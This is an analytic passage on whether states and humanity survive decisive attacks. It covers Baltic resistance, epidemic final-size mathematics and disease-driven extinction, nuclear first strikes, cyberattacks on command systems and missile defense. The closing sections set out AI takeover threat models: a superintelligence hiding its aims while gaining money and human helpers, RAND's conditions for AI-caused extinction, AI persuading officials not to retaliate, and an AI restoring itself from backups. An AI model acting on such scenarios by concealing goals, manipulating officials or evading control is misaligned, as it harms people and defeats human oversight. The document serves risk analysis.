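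Repression alone cannot explain the difference from wartime Poland, where the Germans killed on a far larger scale and the underground kept growing. Germany was losing a world war and had only five years, while the Soviet Union had as long as it needed and no friendly army was coming to help the partisans. Unlike the Taliban, who later had Pakistan, the partisans had no safe territory next door. Outside sanctuary fits these cases better than any other single cause, though there are too few cases to rule out other causes.

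The Baltic states regained their independence in 1991. The United States had never recognized the Soviet annexation and had let the Baltic states' prewar diplomats keep working in Washington, which preserved a legal claim to statehood. That claim became useful only because the Soviet Union was collapsing and there were still Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians who wanted their own states.

### Preparing for occupation

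The same three countries now prepare for occupation in peacetime. Fiala (2019), in *Resistance Operating Concept*, traces the effort to seminars that the US special operations headquarters in Europe began in 2014 with Baltic, Nordic and other partner nations to agree on common terms for resistance and unconventional warfare. In the published version, Fiala, Smith and Löfberg (2020) propose that a country organize and legally authorize its resistance before any invasion, as one layer of national defense. Military Times' *Less door kicking, more resistance* (2021) reports that the concept serves as "a planning guide" for the United States and vulnerable partners.

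The plan also covers resilience in peacetime, which it defines as the "will and ability to withstand external pressures" (quoted in Jones 2022) or recover from them. Poland's underground had to work out its chain of command after the defeat, whereas a prepared resistance could choose its leaders, hide radios and settle who speaks for the state while the government is still in the country. But advance planning creates lists of names, and an occupier who captured one could arrest a whole network at once. Ukraine passed a national resistance law in 2021, and its underground in Russian-occupied areas is the nearest there is to a test of such planning, though most of the results are secret.

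Estonia also keeps a copy of essential government data in Luxembourg. e-Estonia's *Data Embassy* describes a high-security data center under Estonia's complete control, with the same immunity as a physical embassy. The center can run the most critical government services as well as store backups. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), the two countries' prime ministers signed the agreement in June 2017 so that services could continue if a disaster, cyberattack or power failure stopped the data centers in Estonia.

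In November 2026 Estonia was building a cloud-based "digital twin" of its state infrastructure so that the government could keep operating from abroad if the country were occupied, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Estonia builds cloud government backup in case of Russian invasion* (2026), which cites Politico. With working registers, a government in exile could still confirm who is a citizen, record who owned which house and pay pensions to refugees, but it would have no police on the streets of Tallinn. The copies could also suffer a common-cause failure if a malicious update corrupted the systems both in Estonia and abroad.

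A server in Luxembourg is useful only while the host country remains free and functioning, as was true of the Polish government's offices in London. Norway's ships needed open ports, de Gaulle needed Britain and then Africa, and the Taliban needed Pakistan. An attack that struck every country at once would remove the hosts, the foreign income and the governments that grant recognition. Survivors would have to rebuild political authority with only the people and records left at home. The Baltic partisans held out in nearly that position for about eight years, but they could still get food from farms the war had not destroyed.

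## Why epidemics rarely kill every member of a host population

Resistance movements, exile governments and repair crews all need people, and a disease could in principle kill them while leaving the farms and factories standing. An attacker who used one would not have to find every victim, because people infect each other. Spreading a population over more towns offers little protection if travelers keep moving between them. Yet disease has rarely wiped out a whole species, partly because an infection spreads more slowly as fewer susceptible hosts remain.

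### The final-size equation

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects in a population where everyone is susceptible. An outbreak can grow only if R0 is above 1. As people catch the disease, fewer remain susceptible. If R0 is 3, growth stops once two thirds of the population have caught the disease, because each case then produces only one more. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, call this share, 1 − 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold. They note that many new cases can still follow, because many people are already infected when the population reaches the threshold.

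The final-size equation gives the share of the population, z, that has caught the disease by the end:

z = 1 − e^(−R0 z)

If each infected person exposes R0 others at random, and a fraction z of the population is eventually infected, the average person is exposed R0 × z times. The chance of never being exposed is e^(−R0 z), by the same rule that gives the share of ground left untouched by bombs falling at random. The fraction who escape infection is therefore 1 − z = e^(−R0 z). *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) explains the equation as the chance of escaping the infection pressure from everyone who fell ill. For R0 = 3, z is about 0.94, so the average person is exposed 2.82 times and about 6 percent of people, or e^(−2.82), escape.

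If the disease kills 99 percent of the people who catch it, about 7 percent of the population survives. Most of them never caught it, and the rest recovered. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that would be more than 500 million survivors.

This result assumes that infected people meet fewer others as the population shrinks. In *On the Final Size of Epidemics Within Herds*, Diekmann, de Koeijer and Metz (1996) modeled animals that keep the same number of contacts however many die. Their example was seals, which lie about equally far apart on a sandbank whatever the colony's size. Immune seals take up some of an infected seal's contacts, but dead seals do not. If R0 were 3 and the disease killed 99 percent of those it infected, fewer than one animal in a million would escape infection. About 1 percent would survive, almost all of them by recovering.

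| R0 | Share infected if contacts fall as hosts die | Survivors if contacts fall as hosts die | Survivors if contacts stay constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 42% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 80% | 21% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 94% | 7% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

(The survivor columns assume that the disease kills 99 percent of those infected.)

The 1996 paper describes the difference between the two versions as small unless R0 is just above 1. That is fair for the death toll, which at an R0 of 3 rises only from 93 to 99 percent. The number of survivors falls to a seventh, but the remaining 1 percent of humanity would still be 82 million people.

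Both versions also assume that everyone mixes in the same way. *Generality of the Final Size Formula for an Epidemic* shows that the standard formula holds however long people stay infectious, but fails if, for example, a small core group has most of the contacts. Suppose that R0 is 3 within a fifth of the population and 0.8 within the rest, and the two groups hardly meet. The outbreak at first grows as fast as it would if R0 were 3 throughout the population, but it infects only about 19 percent of people. *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* (2023) extends the equation to populations whose members differ in susceptibility and contacts, and shows that some members of every type escape infection.

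### General and contingent protections

Infections also die out by chance, which epidemiologists call fade-out. *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence* gives the standard result that a single case starts an epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R0. When R0 is 3, one introduction in three fails to start an epidemic. An established disease can fade out too. In the 1950s the statistician Maurice Bartlett found that measles tended to disappear from smaller communities, which had too few births to sustain it, until someone brought it back.

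Fade-out protects a host species best when transmission depends on density. If R0 is 3 at full density and falls in proportion to density, it reaches 1 when two thirds of the hosts are gone, and the disease then declines. De Castro and Bolker report in *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (2005) that in the simplest density-dependent models, a parasite with only one host species always dies out before its host.

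Human diseases fit this pattern poorly. According to *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling*, blood tests for a range of infections that pass directly between people are broadly consistent with an R0 that stays the same in large and small populations. *Population models with singular equilibrium* also notes that researchers consider this type of transmission more realistic for most human diseases. People in a village still come into contact with family, coworkers and others at the shop. For humans, the 1 percent in the table is therefore a safer starting point than the 7 percent, unless people change how they live.

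Brauer (2019), in *The Final Size of a Serious Epidemic*, argues that people's response to a serious disease is likely to make the epidemic considerably smaller. If everyone halved their contacts from the start, an R0 of 3 would become 1.5, and the share infected would fall from 94 to 58 percent. But people have to know about the danger in time and have enough food at home to avoid others.

Hosts are completely protected from a disease for as long as they stay isolated from it. Several Hawaiian bird species survive only in mountain forests too cold for avian malaria to be transmitted, which means below about 13°C. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, warn that 2°C of warming would move that limit uphill, above the present forest on the island of Hawaii.

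Some hosts may also carry genes that help them resist or tolerate an infection. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* models populations that adapt to a new disease before it eliminates them. In the model, extinction was generally more likely when populations could not adapt, and least likely when individuals could recover with immunity.

In any disease that spreads through a limited number of random contacts, some hosts can escape infection by chance, though this may save very few. Every disease also needs some route of infection. Resistance, isolation, caution, falling host density and the evolution of milder strains all depend on the particular hosts and disease.

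### Myxomatosis in Australia

In 1950 Australian scientists tested myxoma virus as a way to kill European rabbits, which had become a pest across much of the continent. The virus causes only a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit, but it causes a lethal disease, myxomatosis, in European rabbits. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers infected wild rabbits at five sites between March and November. The virus spread poorly and seemed to die out, as it had in earlier trials. In December it reappeared and swept across much of southeastern Australia.

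The original strain of myxoma virus killed an estimated 99.8 percent of infected rabbits. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that slightly milder strains, which killed 90 to 99 percent, became dominant within two years, even though people were still releasing highly lethal virus. Mosquitoes carried the infection from sores on the rabbits' skin, so a rabbit that lived longer could infect more mosquitoes. Much milder strains spread poorly because the rabbits' immune systems controlled them. Out of a million infected rabbits, a strain that kills 99.8 percent leaves 2,000 alive, while one that kills 95 percent leaves 50,000.

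Rabbits that survived myxomatosis passed on their resistance. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, collected results from 45 years of trials that exposed rabbits to the virus. Resistance rose rapidly at first, leveled off for ten years, and rose again after the introduction of European rabbit fleas, which also carry the virus. A separate release of the virus in France also led to milder strains and resistant rabbits in Europe.

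Diseases do not always become milder, however. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* finds it likely that growing resistance in rabbits favored more virulent strains again. Kerr and colleagues cite a 1983 analysis by Robert May and Roy Anderson, who showed that evolution leads toward a harmless infection only if the harm to the host does not affect how easily or how long the disease spreads. Rabbits breed within months, but humans take decades to produce a new generation, so in a single pandemic humans would have only the resistance that some of them already carried.

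### How a disease can finish off a species

De Castro and Bolker compared theories of disease-driven extinction with field studies. The field studies most often attributed such extinctions to a small population before the outbreak and to a reservoir, another host that carries the infection. In a population of 50, a disease that kills 95 percent leaves two or three animals, which may all be the same sex or die in a bad winter.

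Falling density no longer protects a threatened species when the disease has a reservoir elsewhere, because the disease can persist without that species. Suppose a common animal carries an infection with little harm and exposes each member of a rare species to it ten times on average. Each member's chance of escaping every exposure is about one in 22,000, so a rare population of 10,000 would more likely than not have no uninfected members left. Maslov and Sneppen (2017), in *Severe population collapses and species extinctions in multi-host epidemic dynamics*, conclude that even a single epidemic could eliminate a species that suffers high mortality from an infection it shares with an abundant species. The environment can also be a reservoir. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome in North American bats can survive in the caves where they hibernate.

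Extinction is also possible in theory when transmission does not fall as the host population thins out, as with many sexually transmitted infections. Tasmanian devils have provided a test of this. They spread a contagious facial cancer by biting each other, often while mating or fighting over food, and it kills nearly every animal that catches it. In 2006, *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* reported no known case of a disease confined to one species driving that species entirely extinct, but raised the fear that this cancer might.

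Early models predicted that a contagious facial cancer would wipe out the Tasmanian devil. Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *The devil in more detail*, report that local populations have fallen by an average of 77 percent, yet devils survive throughout their range. The cancer is slow enough that infected females can often breed before they die. Sick animals have fewer contacts, females' home ranges overlap less after a decline, and the devils have evolved rapidly despite their low genetic diversity. In one model that followed individual animals for 100 years, the devils still died out in 21 percent of simulations. A later version that included evolution predicted a better outcome.

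### Disease in recorded extinctions

In 2006 Smith, Sax and Lafferty reviewed 833 recorded extinctions of animals and plants and could attribute only 31 (less than 4 percent) to infectious disease. McCallum and colleagues think such counts are too low. Few people were looking for pathogens when most of these species disappeared, and disease often acts together with hunting or habitat loss. The last known *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian land snail, died of a parasite at London Zoo, but other causes had already eliminated the species in the wild.

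The amphibian chytrid fungus, which infects frogs' skin, is the worst known case of a disease wiping out host species. It probably originated on the Korean peninsula and spread around the world through the amphibian trade. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked it to declines in about 500 species, and McCallum and colleagues, citing that work, put the extinctions at more than 70. The fungus has nearly every trait that should, in theory, help a disease eliminate its host. It spreads through water, tadpoles carry it in their mouthparts, and tolerant frog species keep it going while vulnerable ones disappear.

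In 2020 Max Lambert and colleagues disputed the figure of 500, arguing that the data and methods behind it were deficient. Scheele's group answered that its critics were accepting too narrow a range of evidence. An earlier review, *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, had found confirmed illness from the fungus in only 15 percent of 421 species listed as threatened by the disease. The number of victims is therefore uncertain, but a lack of tests does not show that the fungus was absent. In Queensland at least 14 frog species vanished or declined severely between 1979 and 1995, along rainforest streams that people had not disturbed. *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community Post-Decline* describes a frog community there that now lives with the fungus.

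The best-documented case of a disease apparently wiping out a mammal species comes from Christmas Island, a 135-square-kilometer island in the Indian Ocean. Visitors in 1887 described its two native rat species as abundant. Black rats arrived by ship in 1899. Residents soon saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths, and by 1908 both native species were apparently extinct. A parasitologist who visited at the time suspected trypanosomes, blood parasites that the black rats' fleas could carry.

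A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean)*, tested 21 museum specimens for the parasite's DNA. They found it in six of the rats collected after 1899, including two native ones, and in none of the three collected earlier. All three early specimens belonged to the second native species, so the study has no before-and-after comparison within either species. Two laboratories fully confirmed only three of the six positive results. Finding the parasite in a dead rat also does not prove that it killed the rat, and black rats may have competed with the native ones or eaten their young. The survival of the island's native shrew until at least 1985 favors disease as the explanation, because the shrew was probably not susceptible to a rat parasite. If disease did kill off the native rats, it reached animals that had a small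 range, no previous exposure and a reservoir species living among them.

### Human numbers, islands and medicine

MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, put the smallest viable population of a species at roughly 50 to 500. Reducing 8.2 billion people to 500 would mean killing all but one in 16 million. Humanity would probably still die out if those 500 were scattered singly over the continents, because they would have to find each other. The 1 percent who survive in the harsher calculation would have a much better chance, since a town of 10,000 would have about 100 survivors.

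Such calculations leave out places that the disease never reaches. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa kept ships' passengers from landing, and the territory recorded no influenza deaths. In neighboring Western Samoa, where officials let an infected ship dock, about a fifth of the population died. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 20 island nations as possible refuges from an extreme pandemic and ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest.

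Many refuges give better protection than one. If 100 isolated communities each had a 10 percent chance of staying uninfected, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all of them would be about one in 38,000. But their fates would not be independent if travelers had carried the disease everywhere before anyone noticed it. Many of the animal extinctions driven by disease have also occurred on small islands, because species there have small populations and have met few diseases before. An inhabited island that closed its ports in time might still run short of fuel, medicine and spare parts.

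Humans can also defend themselves with medicine, which no other host can do. People eradicated smallpox worldwide, whereas McCallum and colleagues know of only one vaccination program that has eliminated a disease from a wild population, the campaign against fox rabies in Europe. But medicine takes time, and it requires laboratories, factories and nurses to keep working during the epidemic.

### The collapse of a state

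A state can fall long before its people die out. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and a large part of the population. The following year the city fell to Hernán Cortés's Spanish force and a much larger army of Indigenous allies. Disease weakened the Aztecs at the moment of attack but did not defeat them by itself. Millions of people survived in central Mexico under Spanish rule.

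Heavy losses do not always destroy a government. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349, yet during the epidemic the king's council issued an ordinance to hold down the wages of the surviving laborers. Most people in England then lived near the fields that fed them. A modern city depends on power engineers, truck drivers and water-treatment staff, and could run out of essentials if enough of them were sick or afraid to go to work, even if nearly all the sick later recovered.

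An epidemic would be a slow and unreliable way to disarm an enemy. The crew of a missile submarine that sailed before the outbreak would be among the most isolated people in the world, and could remain so for months. The attacker would also have to expect the disease to spread back across its own borders.

### Deliberate release and the limits of the animal record

It is harder to judge whether an engineered pathogen could escape these limits, a question RAND researchers have examined in a study of extinction scenarios. Extreme lethality alone would not be enough. MacPhee and Greenwood expect exceptionally lethal outbreaks to run out of hosts unless a reservoir keeps restarting them, and they think a single outbreak could cause extinction "only under the most extreme conditions". Like myxoma virus, an engineered pathogen would also keep evolving after its release, and its makers could not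 control how.

Some of the protections seen in nature could be weaker against a pathogen designed to do harm. People could not count on existing resistance, early warning or the appearance of milder strains. But a disease that spreads from person to person would still have to reach every isolated community, and no published result about natural epidemics suggests a way around that.

Animal records are a poor guide to deliberate release. Most of the diseases in them arrived by accident, often in one place, and nobody was trying to reach the populations that escaped. The main exception is myxomatosis, which people released repeatedly to kill rabbits, but they wanted to reduce rabbit numbers and were not trying to infect every rabbit. The records also leave out much of what would protect people, such as port closures and new vaccines. Human history cannot fill the gap, because a disease that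 killed everyone would have left no one to record it.

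## Scenario studies of technologies that might leave nothing behind

Several weapons, including a pathogen designed to kill everyone, exist only in scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how a future attack might unfold. A scenario's reliability depends on its assumptions, and one way to check them is to first list what a technology would have to do to destroy a large modern state in one blow, then see how much of that each proposed weapon could do.

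### Seven properties of a decisive technology

A weapon can overcome dispersal and concealment only if it reaches every important asset, including those the attacker cannot locate. It also has to work on silos and deep bunkers as well as on trucks to overcome hardening. Redundancy is harder to overcome, unless the assets share a weakness, such as a code that every launcher depends on.

The attack must also happen everywhere at once or stay secret until it is complete, because an enemy with warning can launch its missiles, send submarines to sea or close its ports. The damage must then outlast efforts to repair it. Iranian crews dug out most of their blocked missile tunnels within weeks of the ceasefire.

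The attacker must then be willing to go ahead, which requires great confidence in a method that has not been fully tested. The method also must not endanger the attacker by spreading back across the border or provoking a third country into retaliating.

These properties can partly substitute for each other. For example, a weapon that exploits a shared weakness may not need to find or overpower each target. The table compares four classes of technology, assuming that each works about as well as its supporters hope.

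| Property | Tracking and precise strike | Disabling command systems | Missile defense | Self-spreading agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches assets at unknown locations | Only if tracking is complete | Yes, if they need orders | Yes, once a missile is in flight | Yes, except isolated ones |
| Works on hardened targets | Silos, but not the deepest bunkers | Yes | Does not need to | Not on people in sealed shelters |
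| Simultaneous, or secret until complete | Possible for the strike | Possible | No, construction is visible | Slow, and visible in the end |
| Exploits a shared weakness | No | Yes, if there is one | No | Yes |
| Outlasts repair | Yes, for destroyed weapons | Probably not | Only while it keeps working | Possibly |
| Certain enough without a full test | No | No | Only in part | No |
| Safe for the attacker | Only if nothing survives | Only if no crew fires without orders | Yes, if it works | No |

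### Tracking every weapon and striking at once

The researcher and blogger Govind Pimpale thinks this kind of attack is most feasible as a surprise in peacetime, when most bombers and mobile launchers are at known bases and the attacker has only a handful of submarines to find. Some missiles could arrive in under 10 minutes, and Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a reply.

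More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make the attack easier for a government to contemplate. But it would also leave the victim better able to rebuild its weapons.

Certainty is the hardest property to achieve. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president might not believe it, or might believe it but still not act on it with hundreds of warheads at stake. Being sure of every location also requires being sure that every deception has been detected.

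AI could also improve deception. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes software that inserts fake objects into satellite images, and swarms of underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. An attacker that finds as many submarines as it expected cannot be sure all of them are real. The essay concludes that a decisive lead in this contest may be short-lived and hard to recognize at the time. Some countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads or driving mobile launchers faster, need no advanced technology.

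### Disabling the command system

A cyberattack on command systems could exploit a flaw in software used throughout the network and stop orders from reaching silos, aircraft and submarines at the same moment, however well each was hidden or hardened. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. The American system consists of more than 150 separate systems, but that number is not a measure of how many would fail together.

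The effect might not last long enough for other attacks to destroy the weapons. A cyberattack leaves them intact, and Winter-Levy thinks its main use would be to give other attacks time. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts the delay from a decapitation strike at minutes or hours. A missile can reach a silo in half an hour, but in Stefanick's example ten attack submarines needed months to find five missile submarines. Meanwhile, a British submarine commander who heard nothing from home could open the letter of last resort.

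Testing is also difficult. The attacker probably has to stay inside the enemy's network for a long time, which risks discovery, and cannot test the malware there because a test might look like the start of a war. The attacker can practice on a copy of the network, but the copy will be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real network, whose design is closely guarded.

A government that feared such an attack could change its launch procedures. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that it might give more people authority to launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. With the automatic system, cutting communications would trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent, but an ordinary power failure might also trigger a launch. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily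 dangerous.

### Missile defense and the cost-exchange ratio

Missile defense matters most in combination with a first strike. If the strike destroys 95 percent of an arsenal and the defense intercepts 90 percent of what remains, 0.5 percent of the arsenal gets through. Without the defense, the strike would have to destroy 99.5 percent of the arsenal to achieve the same result.

This would help the attacker greatly, but it still might not be enough. If the target had 400 single-warhead missiles, two would land on average, and the chance that none landed would be about 13 percent. With only 20 missiles, the chance that none landed would be 90 percent. These figures assume that each missile's chance of landing is independent of the others. If the survivor is a submarine with 200 warheads, a 90 percent defense lets 20 of them through.

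The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale estimates that each has a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing three at each warhead would stop 91 percent of warheads if the misses were independent, but there are only enough interceptors to do this for 14 warheads. The chance of stopping all 14 would be about one in four.

When a defender builds more interceptors, the enemy has a reason to build more missiles, so the outcome depends partly on which is cheaper. The cost-exchange ratio compares the price of an additional weapon with the price of neutralizing it. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), an essay in AI Frontiers, gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. The defender must then spend ten dollars for every dollar the enemy spends on missiles. If AI reduced the price of the interceptor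 to $100,000, the defender would spend only ten cents.

This example assumes one interceptor per missile. If the missile also released nine convincing decoys, and the defense fired three interceptors at every object, the defense would use 30 interceptors, costing $3 million in total. The missile would again be cheaper than the interceptors used against it, unless the decoys were expensive.

Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released any decoys. But they circle the earth, so nearly all of them are in the wrong place when a missile takes off. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a constellation of 7,800 interceptors would account for more than 60 percent of Golden Dome's total cost of nearly $1.2 trillion, yet could engage only ten targets at once.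 That is roughly $70 billion per target. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors.

Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors. At the CBO's ratio of interceptors to targets, it could engage about 130 missiles at once. If AI cut the cost per interceptor tenfold, the constellation would cost roughly $900 billion over 20 years, which a superpower could afford. That is still about $7 billion for each missile it could engage at once, far more than a missile costs.

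A first strike makes this comparison less lopsided. If it destroys 95 percent of any missiles the enemy adds, the enemy has to build 20 for one more to survive, which would cost $2 billion assuming each missile costs $100 million. The enemy would probably do better to spend the money on hiding its missiles. It could also avoid the defense with a nuclear torpedo, such as Russia's Poseidon, or a smuggled bomb.

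### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a defense against all kinds of missile attack, including those by major powers. The resulting program, Golden Dome, now has a narrower first goal. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes two stages, which the program's head, General Michael Guetlein, announced in September. The first, due by 2028, would combine existing systems to defend against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". The second, due by 2035, would add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

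Trump first put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion, according to Hussein (2026) in *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*. Guetlein puts it at $185 billion over ten years. The CBO's estimate of $1.2 trillion covers 20 years and a system that would carry out all of Trump's order. Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it.

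The space interceptors are still at an early stage. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027. Guetlein conceded in April that the interceptors might cost too much (Defense One, *Space-based missile defense may cost too much for Golden Dome's 12-figure spending*, 2026).

Funding is also uncertain. In November a Republican-led Senate committee drafted a bill that would sharply cut the administration's $17 billion request (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The White House has asked Congress to allow $5 billion more under a continuing resolution, a stopgap spending law (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*, 2026). The program's deputy director says work is continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director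 argues*, 2026). Even with full funding, construction would take years, and Russia and China could watch it and respond.

### Agents that spread by themselves

An attacker who released a disease or a self-copying machine would not need a list of targets. Growth by doubling could also hide the danger until late. Something that doubled every day would cover less than 1 percent of a country a week before it covered the whole country.

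An agent that spreads by contact misses people who are isolated, such as the crew of a missile submarine at sea. Disease also does not damage missiles in their silos, so the attacked country could still retaliate while its people were falling ill.

Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself in the open from raw materials, so any estimates of its speed and energy needs are guesses. If all the copies had the same design, they would share its flaws, and one good countermeasure might stop them all. The attacker would also need a reliable way to keep the machines out of its own territory. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale argues that whether a weapon is decisive depends on who holds it. A terrorist group might accept the death of nearly everyone, but a democratic government would not.

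### Four views of what AI could change

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive AI in most circumstances. An attacker has to defeat submarines, trucks, silos and command systems at once, while the defender only has to make the attacker's success doubtful. Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly, especially when a mistake could be fatal.

They make an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. The danger would then depend on whether the leading state could turn its advantage into weapons faster than its rivals could adapt. Winter-Levy notes that rivals can see interceptors and ocean sensors under construction, but may not notice software that finds launchers in data the leader already collects. Even if deterrence held, attempts to protect it, such as giving more officers the authority to launch,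 could cause accidents.

Pimpale gives more weight to cost, arguing that a disarming strike has so far been too expensive. By the mid-2030s, in this view, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the country in the lead. Pimpale supports this with a breakdown of spending at two rocket companies, where research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 percent. Most of this spending pays for mental work that AI might do.

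These figures support a smaller saving than tenfold. Even if both categories fell to zero, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, a two- to threefold saving. To reach tenfold, the companies would also have to cut the remaining costs, including materials and the wages of welders and technicians, by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that many components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. Tenfold savings are therefore possible, but only if suppliers automate too.

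Which side is right also depends on the size of the AI lead. A rival with equally good AI would save just as much on missiles and decoys. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry. It considers Russia more vulnerable in the long run and the smaller nuclear powers much easier to disarm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the dangers of AI, doubt that such comparisons are useful. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at every mental task, would win by means that people cannot foresee. Similarly, a beginner playing a strong chess program can be confident of losing without being able to predict any of its moves. If they are right, the decisive technology may fall outside the four classes above.

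The chess example is convincing when both players start with enough pieces, but no program can win with only a king, and a new AI might have no factories or weapons of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that it could first gain money and human helpers, and hide its aims until it was ready. The argument then depends on whether people would notice in time, which a comparison of intelligence cannot settle. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake about AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to assume it could do anything.

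For the 2025 RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-person team set out to disprove the idea that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to kill them all. Lead researcher Michael Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team found that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible threat, though an attacker would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Extreme warming could also make the planet uninhabitable, but only if someone secretly produced enormous quantities of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide.

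The team concluded that an AI could succeed only if it aimed at extinction, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its purpose, and kept operating after society had collapsed. According to a passage quoted in The Sociable, a capable attacker might also combine several methods. This can cover the gaps in each one, but it also requires more preparation, which others might discover.

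RAND's standard is human extinction, which is much harder to cause than the defeat of a society because numbers and dispersal protect the species far better than they protect any state. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the same death rate would leave the United States with about 34,000 people scattered over a continent.

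### Winning without a clean sweep

A powerful attacker might not need to destroy anyone's ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a country with a large lead in AI could build overwhelming conventional forces and then demand a series of small concessions, none of which would seem worth a nuclear war. The essay concedes that the main difficulty is knowing in advance which demand would trigger nuclear retaliation, which nobody can do.

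Winter-Levy doubts that wealth or technology gives a state much power over a nuclear rival's vital interests. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage has let the richer side dictate terms. The outcome of a confrontation between nuclear states depends less on wealth or technology than on which side cares more and will run the greater risk.

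That protection leaves much of the world uncovered. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. A country with far better AI could win many such wars without attacking a nuclear power directly. Its rivals might keep their own territory but lose their influence abroad.

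Subversion would target leaders instead of weapons. An AI might learn to persuade officials not to resist or retaliate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects this to be effective against officials without AI advisers, but thinks that such advisers would limit it. A country without an AI industry would have to import them, perhaps from the state trying to persuade its officials.

A rival might also fall behind until it no longer mattered. The same essay imagines Russia's economy becoming obsolete beside automated American and Chinese industry, and cites the collapse of the Soviet Union after a costly arms race. The Soviet state disappeared without a nuclear war, but most of its arsenal passed to Russia, which can still deter an attack. North Korea has also stayed poor for decades without giving up its weapons.

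People could lose control of their own institutions to AI in a similar way. One expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* considers human extinction or complete disempowerment more likely than not, and thinks it could happen quickly or gradually. Submarines and bunkers don't protect against a gradual loss of control, because there may be no attack to respond to. But gradual change also gives people time to notice and resist, unlike a completed first strike.

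An attacker might also care less about retaliation than a human government does. In a comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader argues that an AI could accept the loss of 99 percent of its own side if it could restore itself from the rest. This would undermine deterrence, which assumes the attacker has something to lose. But backup copies of the AI's software would be useless without computers, power stations and someone or something to repair them, and most of these would be as exposed to nuclear weapons as any other industry.

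### How much a scenario can prove

A scenario can show that a chain of events breaks no known law of physics, or reveal a step that does not work. It cannot give the probability of the whole chain, which may be low even if every step sounds likely, as in Ashton Carter's eight-step war.

Rejecting scenarios one at a time can also be misleading. If ten independent routes each had a 5 percent chance of working, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one worked. But most of these routes require the same large lead in AI, so they are not independent. If nobody gains that lead, nearly all of them fail.

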